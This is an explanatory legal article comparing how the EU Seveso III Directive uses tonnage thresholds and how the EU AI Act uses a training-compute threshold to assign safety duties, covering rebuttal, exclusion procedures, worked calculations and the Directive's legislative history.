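# Contesting quantity thresholds in the Seveso III Directive and the EU AI Act

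## How the two laws use quantity to decide who is regulated

The Seveso III Directive is a European Union law covering industrial sites that hold dangerous substances. It is named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The EU's AI Act covers artificial intelligence, and one of its chapters deals with general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many systems. Each law reserves its heaviest safety duties for a subset of these sites or models and uses a quantity to identify that subset. The quantity is tonnes of a dangerous substance for a chemical site and training compute for an AI model. Training compute is the cumulative number of floating-point operations (FLOP, elementary arithmetic steps) used to train the model.

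A quantity is fairly easy to check, but both laws use it as a proxy for something harder to measure. Seveso III uses tonnes to estimate the potential for a major accident, and the AI Act uses training compute to estimate what a model can do. These estimates are sometimes wrong, and the two laws differ a good deal in who may then correct the result and how.

### Tonnes on a site

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, applies to "establishments". An establishment is the whole location under one operator's control, so a refinery's tanks, pipework and jetties count together. The Directive excludes military sites, radiation hazards, transport between sites and most mining. Whether it covers any other site depends on Annex I, which sets two qualifying quantities for most substances. A site that holds at least the smaller quantity but less than the larger is a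 lower-tier establishment, and one that holds at least the larger is upper-tier.

For chlorine, the European Union set these quantities at 10 and 25 tonnes. For natural gas and liquefied flammable gases such as LPG, they are 50 and 200 tonnes, and for methanol, 500 and 5,000 tonnes. A waterworks with 12 tonnes of chlorine is therefore in the lower tier, while a methanol depot must hold more than forty times that weight to be in the same tier.

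Under Annex I of the Seveso III Directive, a substance without its own entry is subject to the threshold quantities for its hazard category, and some categories account for how a site handles the substance. Common flammable liquids have a lower-tier threshold of 5,000 tonnes. This drops to 50 tonnes where high pressure or temperature may create a major-accident hazard, and to 10 tonnes where the site keeps the liquid above its boiling point.

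What counts is the largest quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time. An operator may ignore a substance that amounts to 2% or less of its qualifying quantity, provided that it sits where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. Sites that hold several substances, each below its own line, must add up the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity on site and Q is the qualifying quantity for the same substance. The operator calculates the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and a result of 1 or more for any of them puts the site in the tier. For example, a site might hold 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, both toxic to inhale. Neither reaches its lower-tier quantity (10 and 50 tonnes), but 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2, so the site is in the lower tier. With the upper-tier quantities of 25 and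 200 tonnes, the sum is only 0.39, so the site is not in the upper tier.

Every operator covered by the Directive must notify the national authority of what it holds, write and implement a major-accident prevention policy, and be ready to prove that it has taken all necessary measures. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report that analyses the possible accident scenarios, draw up an internal emergency plan, and give the authorities the information they need to plan for emergencies outside the site.

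The Directive covered 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). On average 43% were upper-tier, or about 4,750 sites. Germany had 34% of all establishments. The most common activity was power generation, supply and distribution (15%), followed by fuel storage (11%) and wholesale and retail (9%), so many of the operators are not chemical manufacturers.

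### Operations in a training run

The AI Act also has a lighter and a heavier set of duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The provider, meaning the company or other body that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, then has the lighter duties. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

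The heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is a large-scale risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the Union market. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* gives chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and cyber offence as examples of systemic risk. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A model above this threshold counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

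A provider whose model crosses that line must notify the Commission within two weeks. It then has four further duties, which activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a law firm's copy of the provision, sets out:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track and report serious incidents;
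- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Nobody can weigh training compute, so the provider has to estimate it. For large dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission gives a standard approximation:

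C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments the model learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

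Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at roughly 111 billion parameters. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, from the German trade magazine Digital Magazin, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR estimates about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which is close to the larger example.

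The formula would overstate the compute of a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It also covers a training run, whereas the legal figure is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the provider later discards. The legal figure excludes model evaluations, failed experiments and the compute used to train a "parent" model that the provider then distils into a smaller one. This last exclusion matters because the smaller model may inherit much of the parent's ability.

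A provider may instead estimate compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and average utilisation. At the speed and utilisation in the Commission's worked example, a single Nvidia H100 chip would take about 5.6 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. Whichever method the provider chooses, the Commission accepts an error margin of 30%. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true figure of 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

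Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Developers must also reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can usually tell before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold, whereas its capabilities can't be tested until there is a model to test.

### Scope rule, presumption and designation

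Despite these similarities, the two thresholds differ in legal type, which explains most of the differences in how to contest them.

A scope rule applies whenever its condition holds, whatever the danger in the particular case. For example, a driver who exceeds the speed limit has broken the law even if they prove that the road was empty. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that is treated as true once one fact is established, unless the affected party disproves it. Under the AI Act, a designation is a Commission decision that a model presents systemic risk, and it does not depend on the compute threshold.

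The Seveso tonnages are a scope rule. Under Article 3 of the Directive, a site's tier depends only on the quantities present. If the waterworks with 12 tonnes of chlorine installed excellent double containment, and its engineers could show that no foreseeable leak would reach the neighbours, the site would still be a lower-tier establishment. The containment would affect how the operator fulfils its duties, because the prevention policy must be proportionate to the hazards, but not whether it has them. The operator could leave the Directive's scope by cutting its stock below 10 tonnes, if it held nothing else of note, but the Directive gives a single site no way to escape its tier by arguing that 12 tonnes are safe.

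Article 51(2) of the AI Act works differently because its threshold is only evidence. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which make it a model with systemic risk. A provider can accept the compute figure but dispute that the model has those capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to submit arguments for this with its notification, and the Commission's guidelines place the burden of producing evidence on the provider.

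A chemical site that falls short of every qualifying quantity and of the summation rule is outside the Directive, whereas a model below 10^25 FLOP only avoids the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. It may still have them, in which case it meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) whatever its compute. In practice, meeting that condition has little effect by itself, because the Commission currently treats compute thresholds as the only triggers for a provider's duty to notify. Such a model instead comes under the Act's extra duties through designation by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. For a model designated under Annex XIII, those duties begin when the Commission informs the provider.

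### Catching the harmless and missing the dangerous

Any threshold of this sort can include harmless cases and miss dangerous ones. Coarse lumps of a toxic solid count the same as an equal weight of fine powder, although the lumps cannot drift across a fence, and a developer can use 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that turns out mediocre. Conversely, nine tonnes of chlorine next to a school may fall outside Seveso III while ten tonnes in open country fall within it. Digital Magazin raises a similar objection for AI, that a highly efficient design may develop more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful model just above the threshold.

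| Error | Seveso III | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the harmless | Article 4: the Commission assesses a substance and may propose legislation to exclude it for every site | Article 52(2): a provider argues that its own model presents no systemic risk |
| Missing the dangerous | No power to bring in a single site below the qualifying quantities | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4): the Commission designates the model |

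Seveso III has a partial remedy for dangerous materials that the EU's chemical classification rules do not cover, such as some wastes. Note 5 to Annex I provisionally assigns such a material to the closest matching category or named entry if it has equivalent accident potential under the conditions at the site. This fills gaps in the list of substances but does not help with small quantities, because the material must still reach the tonnage for that category or entry, alone or together with other substances.

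The Commission can also change the compute threshold for all providers. Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs it to do so when technical progress makes that necessary, for instance because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change the figure, but the Commission says on its web page about the duties that the threshold is under review. A higher threshold would spare providers of middling models from rebutting the presumption. It would also mean that more of the capable models trained with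 relatively little compute are covered only if the Commission designates them individually.

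## What Seveso Article 4 requires before a substance can be excluded

An operator cannot argue a single site out of its Seveso tier, so Article 4 of the Directive provides for excluding the substance instead. Once a substance is excluded, every site in every member state can stop counting it. Article 4 sets out the test and the procedure for exclusion in four paragraphs.

### From notification to legislation

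A member state that considers a substance free of major-accident hazard must notify the Commission and include its justification, and the Commission must then assess the substance. The Commission can also start an assessment itself "where appropriate", which in effect lets it decide when to do so.

Operators have no right to apply for an exclusion. A company that believes one of its substances is harmless can send data to its national authority or to the Commission and ask for one, but Article 4 gives it no power to make either of them act and no right to appeal a refusal. Manufacturers and trade associations are in the same position. Until the substance is excluded, it counts in full towards the company's tonnage.

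Paragraph 3 lists the information that a notifying state must supply and that the Commission must take into account:

- a comprehensive list of the properties that determine the substance's potential for harm;
- physical and chemical properties, such as boiling point, viscosity and solubility;
- health and physical hazards, including how the substance attacks the body, its ratio of injuries to deaths and its long-term effects;
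- environmental hazards, such as persistence and build-up in living things;
- the EU classification, where one exists;
- the temperatures, pressures and other conditions in which sites store or use the substance, or which it could meet in a foreseeable accident such as a fire.

Laboratory tests and existing safety data can supply most of this. The last item is harder because it depends on what every site holding the substance does with it, and a single company or national authority is unlikely to know that for the whole EU.

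After the assessment, the Commission must present a legislative proposal "if appropriate". This wording seems to leave it some room to decide against a proposal even if it finds that a substance passes the test. Article 4 sets no deadline for the assessment and does not require the Commission to publish it or to explain why it made no proposal.

If the Commission makes a proposal, the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) must adopt it before anything changes, and they may amend or reject it. The Commission cannot exclude a substance on its own, even if its assessment supports doing so. The idea of a special procedure is older than the Directive. In its *Impact assessment study into possible options for amending the Seveso Directive* (2010), the Danish consultancy COWI had already considered a "derogation rule" among the procedures for changing Annex I.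 Article 29 also requires the Commission to take the implementation of Article 4 into account in its four-yearly reports on the Directive.

### What has to be impossible

The Commission must assess whether it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a release of matter or energy that could create a major accident. The impossibility must hold "under both normal and abnormal conditions which can reasonably be foreseen".

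*Assessing the Major Industrial Accident Potential Based on Dangerous Substance Criteria* (Castro Rodriguez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Directive's definition of a major accident as an uncontrolled event, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, that involves dangerous substances and puts human health or the environment at immediate or delayed risk. The definition covers serious danger inside the establishment as well as outside it. A substance that could kill several workers would therefore not qualify for exclusion, even if it could never spread beyond the site.

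Article 4 uses the word "impossible", so a substance cannot be excluded just because an accident is unlikely. Safety engineers often accept the risk of a severe accident if it is rare enough. For example, in Proteus, a Dutch computer model for industrial spills, an accident on the scale of the 1986 Sandoz warehouse fire in Switzerland counts as intolerable only if it is likely to happen more than once in a million years. An accident of that size expected once in ten million years is still possible, so under Article 4 the substance would stay in the Directive.

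The words "in practice" soften this somewhat. It is physically possible to grind almost any solid into fine dust and blow it across a town, but an assessor can reasonably set that scenario aside if nothing that happens at an industrial site could cause it. The assessor would need evidence about industrial processes to rule it out.

"Abnormal conditions" covers accidents such as a burst pipe, a runaway reaction or a fire in the next building. A record of careful handling therefore does little to support an exclusion, because the test assumes that the handling has failed.

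Article 4 counts only failures that can "reasonably be foreseen", but it doesn't list them or set a probability threshold. Fire clearly counts, because paragraph 3 gives it as an example. Earthquakes and floods probably do too, since Annex II requires upper-tier operators to consider them in their safety reports, and it would be odd to treat the same events as unforeseeable under Article 4. An assessor therefore has to list the foreseeable conditions and check each one, because the substance stays in the Directive if a release under any of them could create a major accident.

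### Form, properties and concentration

The Commission must base its assessment on one or more of three characteristics. The first is the physical form of the substance, both in normal processing or handling and after an unplanned loss of containment. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) records what national officials and Commission staff agreed about technical points. It explains that Annex I distinguishes between physical states only where this is clearly specified. However, the difference between coarse lumps and fine powder can matter in an Article 4 assessment.

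Some forms of a substance can fall outside the Directive without an Article 4 exclusion. The Seveso Expert Group gives the example of phosphorus. White phosphorus is covered because it has an EU-wide classification as a substance that catches fire in air, is acutely toxic and harms aquatic life. The other forms have no such classification, and whether they are covered depends on how the manufacturer or importer classifies them. It makes sense to check the classification first, because a substance that meets none of the Annex I categories and has no named entry needs no exclusion.

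The second characteristic is the inherent properties that affect how a substance disperses. Article 4 gives molecular mass and saturated vapour pressure as examples. Vapour pressure determines how much of a liquid can evaporate into the air above it. Molecular mass helps determine where the vapour goes. Chlorine, for instance, is about two and a half times as dense as air, so it tends to flow along the ground, where people can breathe it in.

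The third is the maximum concentration of the substances in a mixture. European rules for transporting dangerous goods by road already use such cut-offs, and do not apply to solutions with less than 8% hydrogen peroxide or with no more than 10% acetic acid. For Article 4, the relevant figure is the highest concentration that sites will hold, so showing that most sites hold a dilute version is not enough.

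The phrase "one or more" governs only what evidence the assessment rests on. The conclusion still has to cover every kind of major accident, so a good result on one characteristic may not be enough. For example, a substance that hardly evaporates may be unable to form a toxic cloud at room temperature but still burn fiercely or poison a river.

### The method written for the Commission

Article 4 does not explain how to carry out the assessment. The Commission discussed a framework for a "derogation methodology" with national experts on 1 February 2013, according to EU Monitor's *Seveso expert group (Seveso)*. It then hired the engineering consultancy AMEC, which worked with the French industrial-risk institute INERIS and EU-VRi, a European body for risk management. They finished their method in December 2014. It is advisory, and an assessor may use a different approach where that suits the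 substance better.

The contractors divided the work into numbered tasks, although an assessor would not follow them in numerical order. Task 1 covers the properties of the substance and how, where and under what conditions industry uses it. It also covers combinations of hazards, such as when a substance is both toxic and flammable.

In Task 4, the assessor identifies the accident scenarios the substance could cause and defines the worst case. The assessor assumes that any possible loss of containment will happen. Since an exclusion would apply throughout the EU, the worst case has to be the worst that could occur anywhere in the EU, not just at a typical site. AMEC's *Methods for assessing environmental consequences* (2014) recommends detailed modelling only if the substance's properties do not rule out every scenario and a model would improve understanding of the danger.

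Task 2 covers models of the consequences for people, and Task 3 covers those for the environment. For a release to air, the assessor defines the scenario and the amount and rate of the release, then uses dispersion software to estimate how far a harmful concentration or level of heat would reach. The assessor then checks whether people, wildlife or protected areas could be within that distance. These models normally describe a particular site, so an Article 4 assessment may need many runs to find the worst conditions in the EU.

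Water is more difficult because the same spill can have very different effects in different places. To illustrate this, AMEC compares downstream concentrations of MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, after 20 tonnes spill within one minute into water flowing at different rates. A small stream dilutes a spill far less than a large river does, and some Seveso sites are next to small streams.

The Dutch Proteus model is an example of an existing tool that an assessor would have to change. It calculates the volume of water in which a spill would exceed the EC50, the concentration that harms half of the test fish, algae or crustaceans. It divides this volume by 15 million cubic metres, a reference volume that reflects the effects of the Sandoz fire, and adjusts for how sensitive the water is. For example, if 15 tonnes of a substance with an EC50 of 1 gram per cubic metre dissolved evenly,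 it would bring 15 million cubic metres of water to that concentration and give an index of 1 before the adjustment.

Proteus then combines the index with the probability of the accident, but AMEC suggests leaving the probability out for Article 4. An assessor would probably also have to ignore the drains and basins that hold back a spill at a well-designed site, and assume the release goes directly into the river or lake. Repeating the calculation for a range of European waters would show how large an area the substance could affect.

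The assessor still needs to decide how much damage makes an accident "major", a question related to Task 6. AMEC proposes starting from Annex VI, which lists the accidents that member states must report to the Commission. These include accidents that kill one person, put six people inside the establishment in hospital for at least 24 hours, or do significant or long-term damage to 10 kilometres of river. These criteria do not define a major accident, and an assessor may need others. Under the UK approach, for example, assessors also consider how long the harm lasts, and do not count damage to surface water as major if the water recovers within a year.

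Even these figures make it hard to exclude a substance that is toxic to aquatic life. A river 50 metres wide and 3 metres deep holds 1.5 million cubic metres of water over 10 kilometres. If the substance in the example above mixed evenly, only 1.5 tonnes would bring all that water to the EC50. The lower-tier quantity for a substance this toxic to aquatic life is 100 tonnes, so a spill of 1.5% of that quantity could be enough. Real spills do not mix evenly and rivers carry them away, but the estimate shows that a substance would have to differ greatly from ordinary aquatic toxicants before an assessor could call the accident impossible.

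Simpler tools, such as Czech and Swedish hazard indexes, have the same problem. They score a substance on properties such as toxicity and solubility, and on the vulnerability of the surroundings. An assessor could assume the most vulnerable surroundings, but AMEC concludes that the resulting score could not show that a major accident was impossible. It could only help compare the substance with others in an early screening.

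The most promising case in the report needs no modelling and involves a substance that sites use only as a liquid but that turns solid at ordinary temperatures. If it escaped, it would set before it could reach a river or a neighbour, so there might be no credible route from the source to anyone or anything it could harm. AMEC suggests that a reasoned argument from physical and chemical properties could be the main element in demonstrating this. That would take far less work than modelling conditions across the EU, which AMEC expects to require extensive analysis that may be out of proportion to the issue. The argument would still have to address a fire hot enough to keep the substance liquid, and the risk to workers close to the leak.

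### Containment and packing

Task 5 deals with two further elements of Article 4, "containment and generic packing", which the Commission should take into account where appropriate, particularly where specific EU legislation covers them. A double-walled tank or a small sealed bottle makes an accident less likely, but under AMEC's *Guidance on how to consider additional elements* (2014), these features count only if they are mandatory throughout the EU. If some sites could lawfully store the substance in a single-walled tank, the worst case would include that tank.

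Containment affects the worst case. Sites can store liquid ammonia at −33 °C and atmospheric pressure, at 0 °C and 4 bar, or at 20 °C and 9 bar. When a tank at 9 bar fails, part of the liquid turns at once into vapour and fine spray, whereas liquid at −33 °C spreads as a cold pool and evaporates more slowly. But the coldest tanks hold more than 5,000 tonnes, compared with less than 800 tonnes for those at 20 °C. It is therefore hard to say in general which kind of storage is safer, and AMEC found none that would make a major accident impossible.

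An applicant for exclusion could also point to the road transport rules, which suggest that splitting a substance into small amounts removes most of the danger. The rules relax some requirements for hydrochloric acid if it travels in bottles of no more than 1 litre, in boxes of no more than 30 kilograms. They also let a lorry carry up to 333 litres of methanol with few requirements.

This argument does not apply well to industrial sites, for two reasons. A lorry drives past a vulnerable place, while an industrial site stays where it is. Packages also fail together in a fire. In a 2002 report, INERIS concluded from the tests it studied that accidents with goods packed in limited quantities still had substantial consequences. Splitting a load can reduce these consequences, but INERIS found no simple relationship between how finely the load is split and how serious the accident is.

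Exemptions based on physical form have the same weakness. The transport rules exempt one aluminium-silicon powder when it is coated, and the rail rules exempt sulphur in pellets or flakes. AMEC points out that a coated or solid substance could still be exposed to a fire and cause a major accident. The exemptions help identify candidates for exclusion, but each candidate still needs its own review of accident scenarios.

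Distance between tanks is even less useful as grounds for exclusion. The 2% rule in Annex I already lets an operator ignore a very small, isolated quantity at a single site. An exclusion would require showing that no site in Europe could have an accident involving all its tanks at once. AMEC considered this impossible to demonstrate and advised against pursuing segregation further.

AMEC thought it foreseeable that the EU could adopt a narrower exclusion, covering a substance only when it is in specific packaging or stored under certain conditions, provided that EU law made those conditions mandatory. This is the contractors' interpretation, as Article 4 refers only to excluding "the dangerous substance concerned". Such an exclusion may still be the more realistic route for a substance that is dangerous in some forms and fairly harmless in others, because Parliament and Council could write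 the conditions into the amending law.

### A toxic liquid that barely evaporates

Vapour pressure is one of the properties that Article 4 gives as an example, and it leads to the simplest argument for exclusion. If almost none of a toxic liquid can evaporate, it seems that it cannot form a dangerous cloud. The ideal gas law gives the greatest concentration of vapour that can normally build up above the liquid:

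c = pM/RT

Here c is the saturated vapour concentration, p is the saturated vapour pressure, M is the molar mass, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. Take a liquid with p = 0.01 Pa and M = 0.2 kg/mol, at 298 K (25 °C):

c = (0.01 × 0.2) / (8.314 × 298) ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ kg/m³ ≈ 0.8 mg/m³

Water at the same temperature gives about 23,000 mg/m³, so this liquid hardly evaporates at all.

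EU classification rules place a liquid in Category 1, the most toxic, if its mist kills half of the test animals within four hours at a concentration of 50 mg/m³ or less. If this liquid were exactly at that limit, Seveso III would apply to a site with 5 tonnes of it. Yet its saturated vapour reaches only 0.8 mg/m³, about one-sixtieth of the lethal concentration, and outdoors the wind would dilute it further. On this evidence, a puddle of the liquid at 25 °C could not produce a lethal cloud.

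Even this conclusion depends on the choice of limit. A concentration that kills half of the test animals is a poor guide to what is safe for people, who include children and the sick. The saturated vapour would exceed a limit one hundred times lower, 0.5 mg/m³. AMEC similarly notes that, for water, some member states use a more protective value than the lethal concentration.

A larger problem is that the formula describes only evaporation at a given temperature. If a pipe under pressure splits, it can throw the liquid into the air as fine droplets, and vapour pressure does not limit how much liquid the air can carry in that form. If a site loses 1 tonne and 1% of it, or 10 kg, stays in the air as mist, that is enough to bring 200,000 cubic metres of air (a layer 10 metres deep over two hectares) to 50 mg/m³. The same volume of air could hold only about 160 grams of the liquid as vapour. A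 toxic solid can cause the same problem if it is released as dust, although its vapour pressure may be lower still.

Fire changes the vapour pressure itself. The Clausius-Clapeyron equation estimates by how much:

ln(p₂/p₁) = (ΔH/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

ΔH is the heat needed to vaporise one mole of the liquid. A value of 80 kJ/mol is plausible for a liquid like this one, and for simplicity the calculation treats it as constant.

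| Temperature | Vapour pressure | Saturated vapour concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0.01 Pa | 0.8 mg/m³ |
| 100 °C | about 6.6 Pa | about 430 mg/m³ |
| 200 °C | about 1,500 Pa | about 78,000 mg/m³ |

The concentration just above the liquid is more than eight times the lethal level at 100 °C and more than 1,500 times at 200 °C. Air would dilute the vapour as it moved away, and some of the vapour would condense into mist as it cooled. The fire might also burn part of the liquid, or break it down into other gases that could be more toxic or less toxic. These effects could make the accident smaller or larger, but an assessor could no longer rely on the figure for 25 °C.

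The liquid could also leave the site without entering the air if firefighters' water washed it into a drain and then a river. A member state that wanted to notify this substance would therefore need separate evidence about spray, fire and water. It might try to show that no industrial process pressurises or heats the liquid, that the liquid and its combustion products do little harm in a fire, and that it is almost harmless to aquatic life. If one site in the EU pumped the liquid at high pressure, the argument about spray would fail unless a binding EU rule prohibited the practice.

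## Why exclusion needs new legislation, and what relief a single site can get

Under Seveso III, only Parliament and Council can exclude a substance. In 2010 the Commission proposed that it could exclude substances by its own decision. It also proposed to considerably widen the relief available under the previous directive, which let national authorities ease one duty for individual sites. Parliament and Council accepted neither proposal.

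### Shorter safety reports under Seveso II

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), or Seveso II, already required operators with larger quantities to write a safety report. Article 9(6) let a member state limit the report to the remaining hazards once the national authority was satisfied that particular substances at the site were "in a state incapable of creating a major-accident hazard". Authorities sent the Commission a list of the sites that received this relief, with reasons.

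In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1994)4* (1994), the draft of Seveso II, each national authority would have published its own criteria, and the Commission would have harmonised them only if necessary. The Council made common criteria compulsory instead. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 June 1998 on harmonised criteria for dispensations* (1998) then set out four, of which a case had to meet at least one:

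- **Physical form:** the substance is a solid, and no release that could create a major-accident hazard is possible under normal or reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions.
- **Containment and quantities:** the packaging and amounts are such that even the largest possible release could not create a major-accident hazard.
- **Location and quantities:** the substance is present in such amounts, and so far from other dangerous substances, that it can neither create a major-accident hazard itself nor set off an accident involving them.
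- **Classification:** the substance belongs to a general hazard category in Annex I but cannot create a major-accident hazard, so the category is inappropriate for this purpose.

Containment and location depend on the site, classification depends on the substance, and physical form can depend on both, since one site may hold a substance as lumps and another as powder. Article 4 of Seveso III also uses the test of normal and abnormal conditions, but there a substance must pass it for every site in the EU.

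Suppose a warehouse held 250 tonnes of a toxic solid in coarse lumps, enough to put it in the upper tier. If the lumps met the first criterion, Article 9(6) allowed the authority to accept a shorter safety report, which saved the operator some analysis and paperwork. The warehouse would still be upper-tier, because under the 1998 Decision the criteria did not affect the qualifying quantities, and it would still need a prevention policy and emergency plans.

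### What the Commission proposed in 2010

Annex I refers to the EU's system for classifying chemicals, which the EU was then replacing. When a substance moves to another hazard category, it can enter or leave the Directive's scope automatically, whether or not it could cause a major accident. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) included three ways to correct such results.

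The first, for substances, would have let the Commission list a harmless substance in a new Part 3 of Annex I, so that the Directive no longer applied to it. The Commission would have done this by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under a power granted by Parliament and Council, which can block the measure but not amend it. The Commission would also have set the criteria for exclusion by delegated act, by 30 June 2013.

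The second was for single sites. It would have let a member state lift Articles 7 to 19 if an authority was satisfied that the substances at a site could not create a major-accident hazard because of their packaging, containment, location or quantity. Those articles covered nearly all the practical duties, including the prevention policy, safety report, emergency plans and inspections. The operator would still have had to take all necessary measures against accidents and notify the authority of what it held. The member state would have had to report each exempt site to the Commission with its reasons, but would not have needed the Commission's approval.

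This exemption would have been a much larger concession to the warehouse than a shorter report. It would also have been risky, because it depended on site conditions but removed the routine inspections that could show whether those conditions still held. The operator would have had to report significant changes in quantity or physical form, so the authority would have relied heavily on the operator's honesty.

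The third was a safeguard clause for dangerous substances missing from Annex I. It would have let a member state take "appropriate measures" against such a substance and notify the Commission, which could then have added it to Annex I by delegated act. The clause would not have covered a site with nine tonnes of chlorine, because chlorine was already on the list.

### What Parliament and Council changed

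The environment committee of the European Parliament (2011), with János Áder as rapporteur, kept the basic structure but narrowed it. The Commission could still exempt substances by delegated act, but each exemption would apply only under specific conditions listed beside the substance in Part 3. The committee explained that these substances would stay within the Directive and receive special treatment only if strict conditions were met. It also moved the four exemption criteria from 1998 into the Directive itself, because they determined the scope of the exemptions and were therefore an essential part of the law.

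For single sites, the committee allowed relief only from upper-tier duties, such as the safety report and emergency plans. Every site would keep at least its lower-tier duties so that the level of protection would not fall. The committee also wanted new legislation before any substance was added to Annex I, because an addition could greatly extend the Directive's scope and have large economic effects.

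The committee was less consistent on quantities. It argued that changes to the main parts of Annex I should go through the full legislative procedure, but it also proposed letting the Commission lower a qualifying quantity by delegated act. The Commission could have used this power after a member state had taken measures because it considered the quantity too high.

Parliament and Council reached a deal on 28 March 2012, after negotiations in which the use of delegated acts was one of the main issues. *Chemical plants will become safer in the EU* (2012), a statement from Áder's political group, the EPP Group, presented the deal as safeguarding Parliament's prerogatives. Members approved the compromise by 593 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions (European Parliament, *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*).

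| Text | Excluding a substance everywhere | Easing duties at one site | Adding a substance to Annex I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso II, 1996 | No special procedure | Shorter safety report | No special procedure |
| Commission proposal, 2010 | Delegated act | Member state may lift Articles 7 to 19 | Member state may act first; Commission may add it by delegated act |
| Parliament committee, 2011 | No full exclusion; conditional exemption by delegated act | Authority may lift upper-tier duties | Member state may act first; adding it needs legislation |
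| Seveso III, 2012 | Legislation after a Commission assessment | No general exemption | Legislation |

The committee had been willing to let the Commission grant exemptions by delegated act, so the requirement for legislation probably came from the later talks with the Council. The committee's reasoning still helps to explain the requirement. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and the committee accepted them for exemptions because these would affect "very specific situations". Article 4 as adopted provides for removing a substance from the Directive altogether, a larger change than the conditional treatment the committee had in mind, so by the same reasoning Parliament and the Council should decide it.

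The recitals of the adopted Directive do include one of the committee's requests, that assessments should start swiftly after a substance's classification changes. This is meant to spare operators and authorities unnecessary work, but the recitals set no deadline.

The Commission may still adopt delegated acts to adapt Annexes II to VI, but not Annex I, to technical progress. According to a Commission report on these powers, Annexes II to VI cover matters including the contents of safety reports and emergency plans, and which accidents member states must report. The powers began on 13 August 2012 and renew every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

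### Relief that remains for a single site

Seveso III dropped the shorter safety report along with the Commission's proposed site exemptions. The main remaining relief is Article 12(8), which lets a national authority decide that an upper-tier site needs no external emergency plan, the plan that public authorities draw up for the area around the site. The authority must base its decision on the safety report and give reasons.

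The European Commission found that authorities most often justified such decisions by concluding that the consequences of an accident would not extend beyond the site boundary or would pose no risk to people or the environment. They also argued that nothing vulnerable was nearby, that an accident would have limited effects, and that hazardous substances were not always present. Article 4 does not allow such site-specific arguments as grounds for excluding a substance.

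If the warehouse's lumps could not travel beyond the site boundary, it might qualify for an exemption from the external emergency plan. Its operator would still have to prepare an internal emergency plan and the full safety report, which the authority needs to make its decision. The exemption would mostly benefit the public authority that would otherwise have to write, test and update the external plan.

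In 2019–2022, an average of 96% of upper-tier sites had either an external plan or permission not to have one. The figure combines both groups, so it does not show how often authorities gave that permission under Article 12(8). The other 4%, roughly 190 sites, reflected either breaches of the Directive or reporting mistakes.

Authorities can also change how often they inspect a site after a systematic appraisal of the hazards. The default is once a year for upper-tier sites and once every three years for lower-tier sites, and the new programme must be at least as effective as the default. A site with low potential impact and a good compliance record may therefore receive fewer visits, although its other duties stay the same.

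The 2% rule in Annex I works differently because it affects how the tier itself is calculated. Under the adopted wording, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2010)781* (2012), small, isolated quantities "shall be ignored". So the operator can apply the rule without asking for an exemption, though it may have to justify the result to an inspector.

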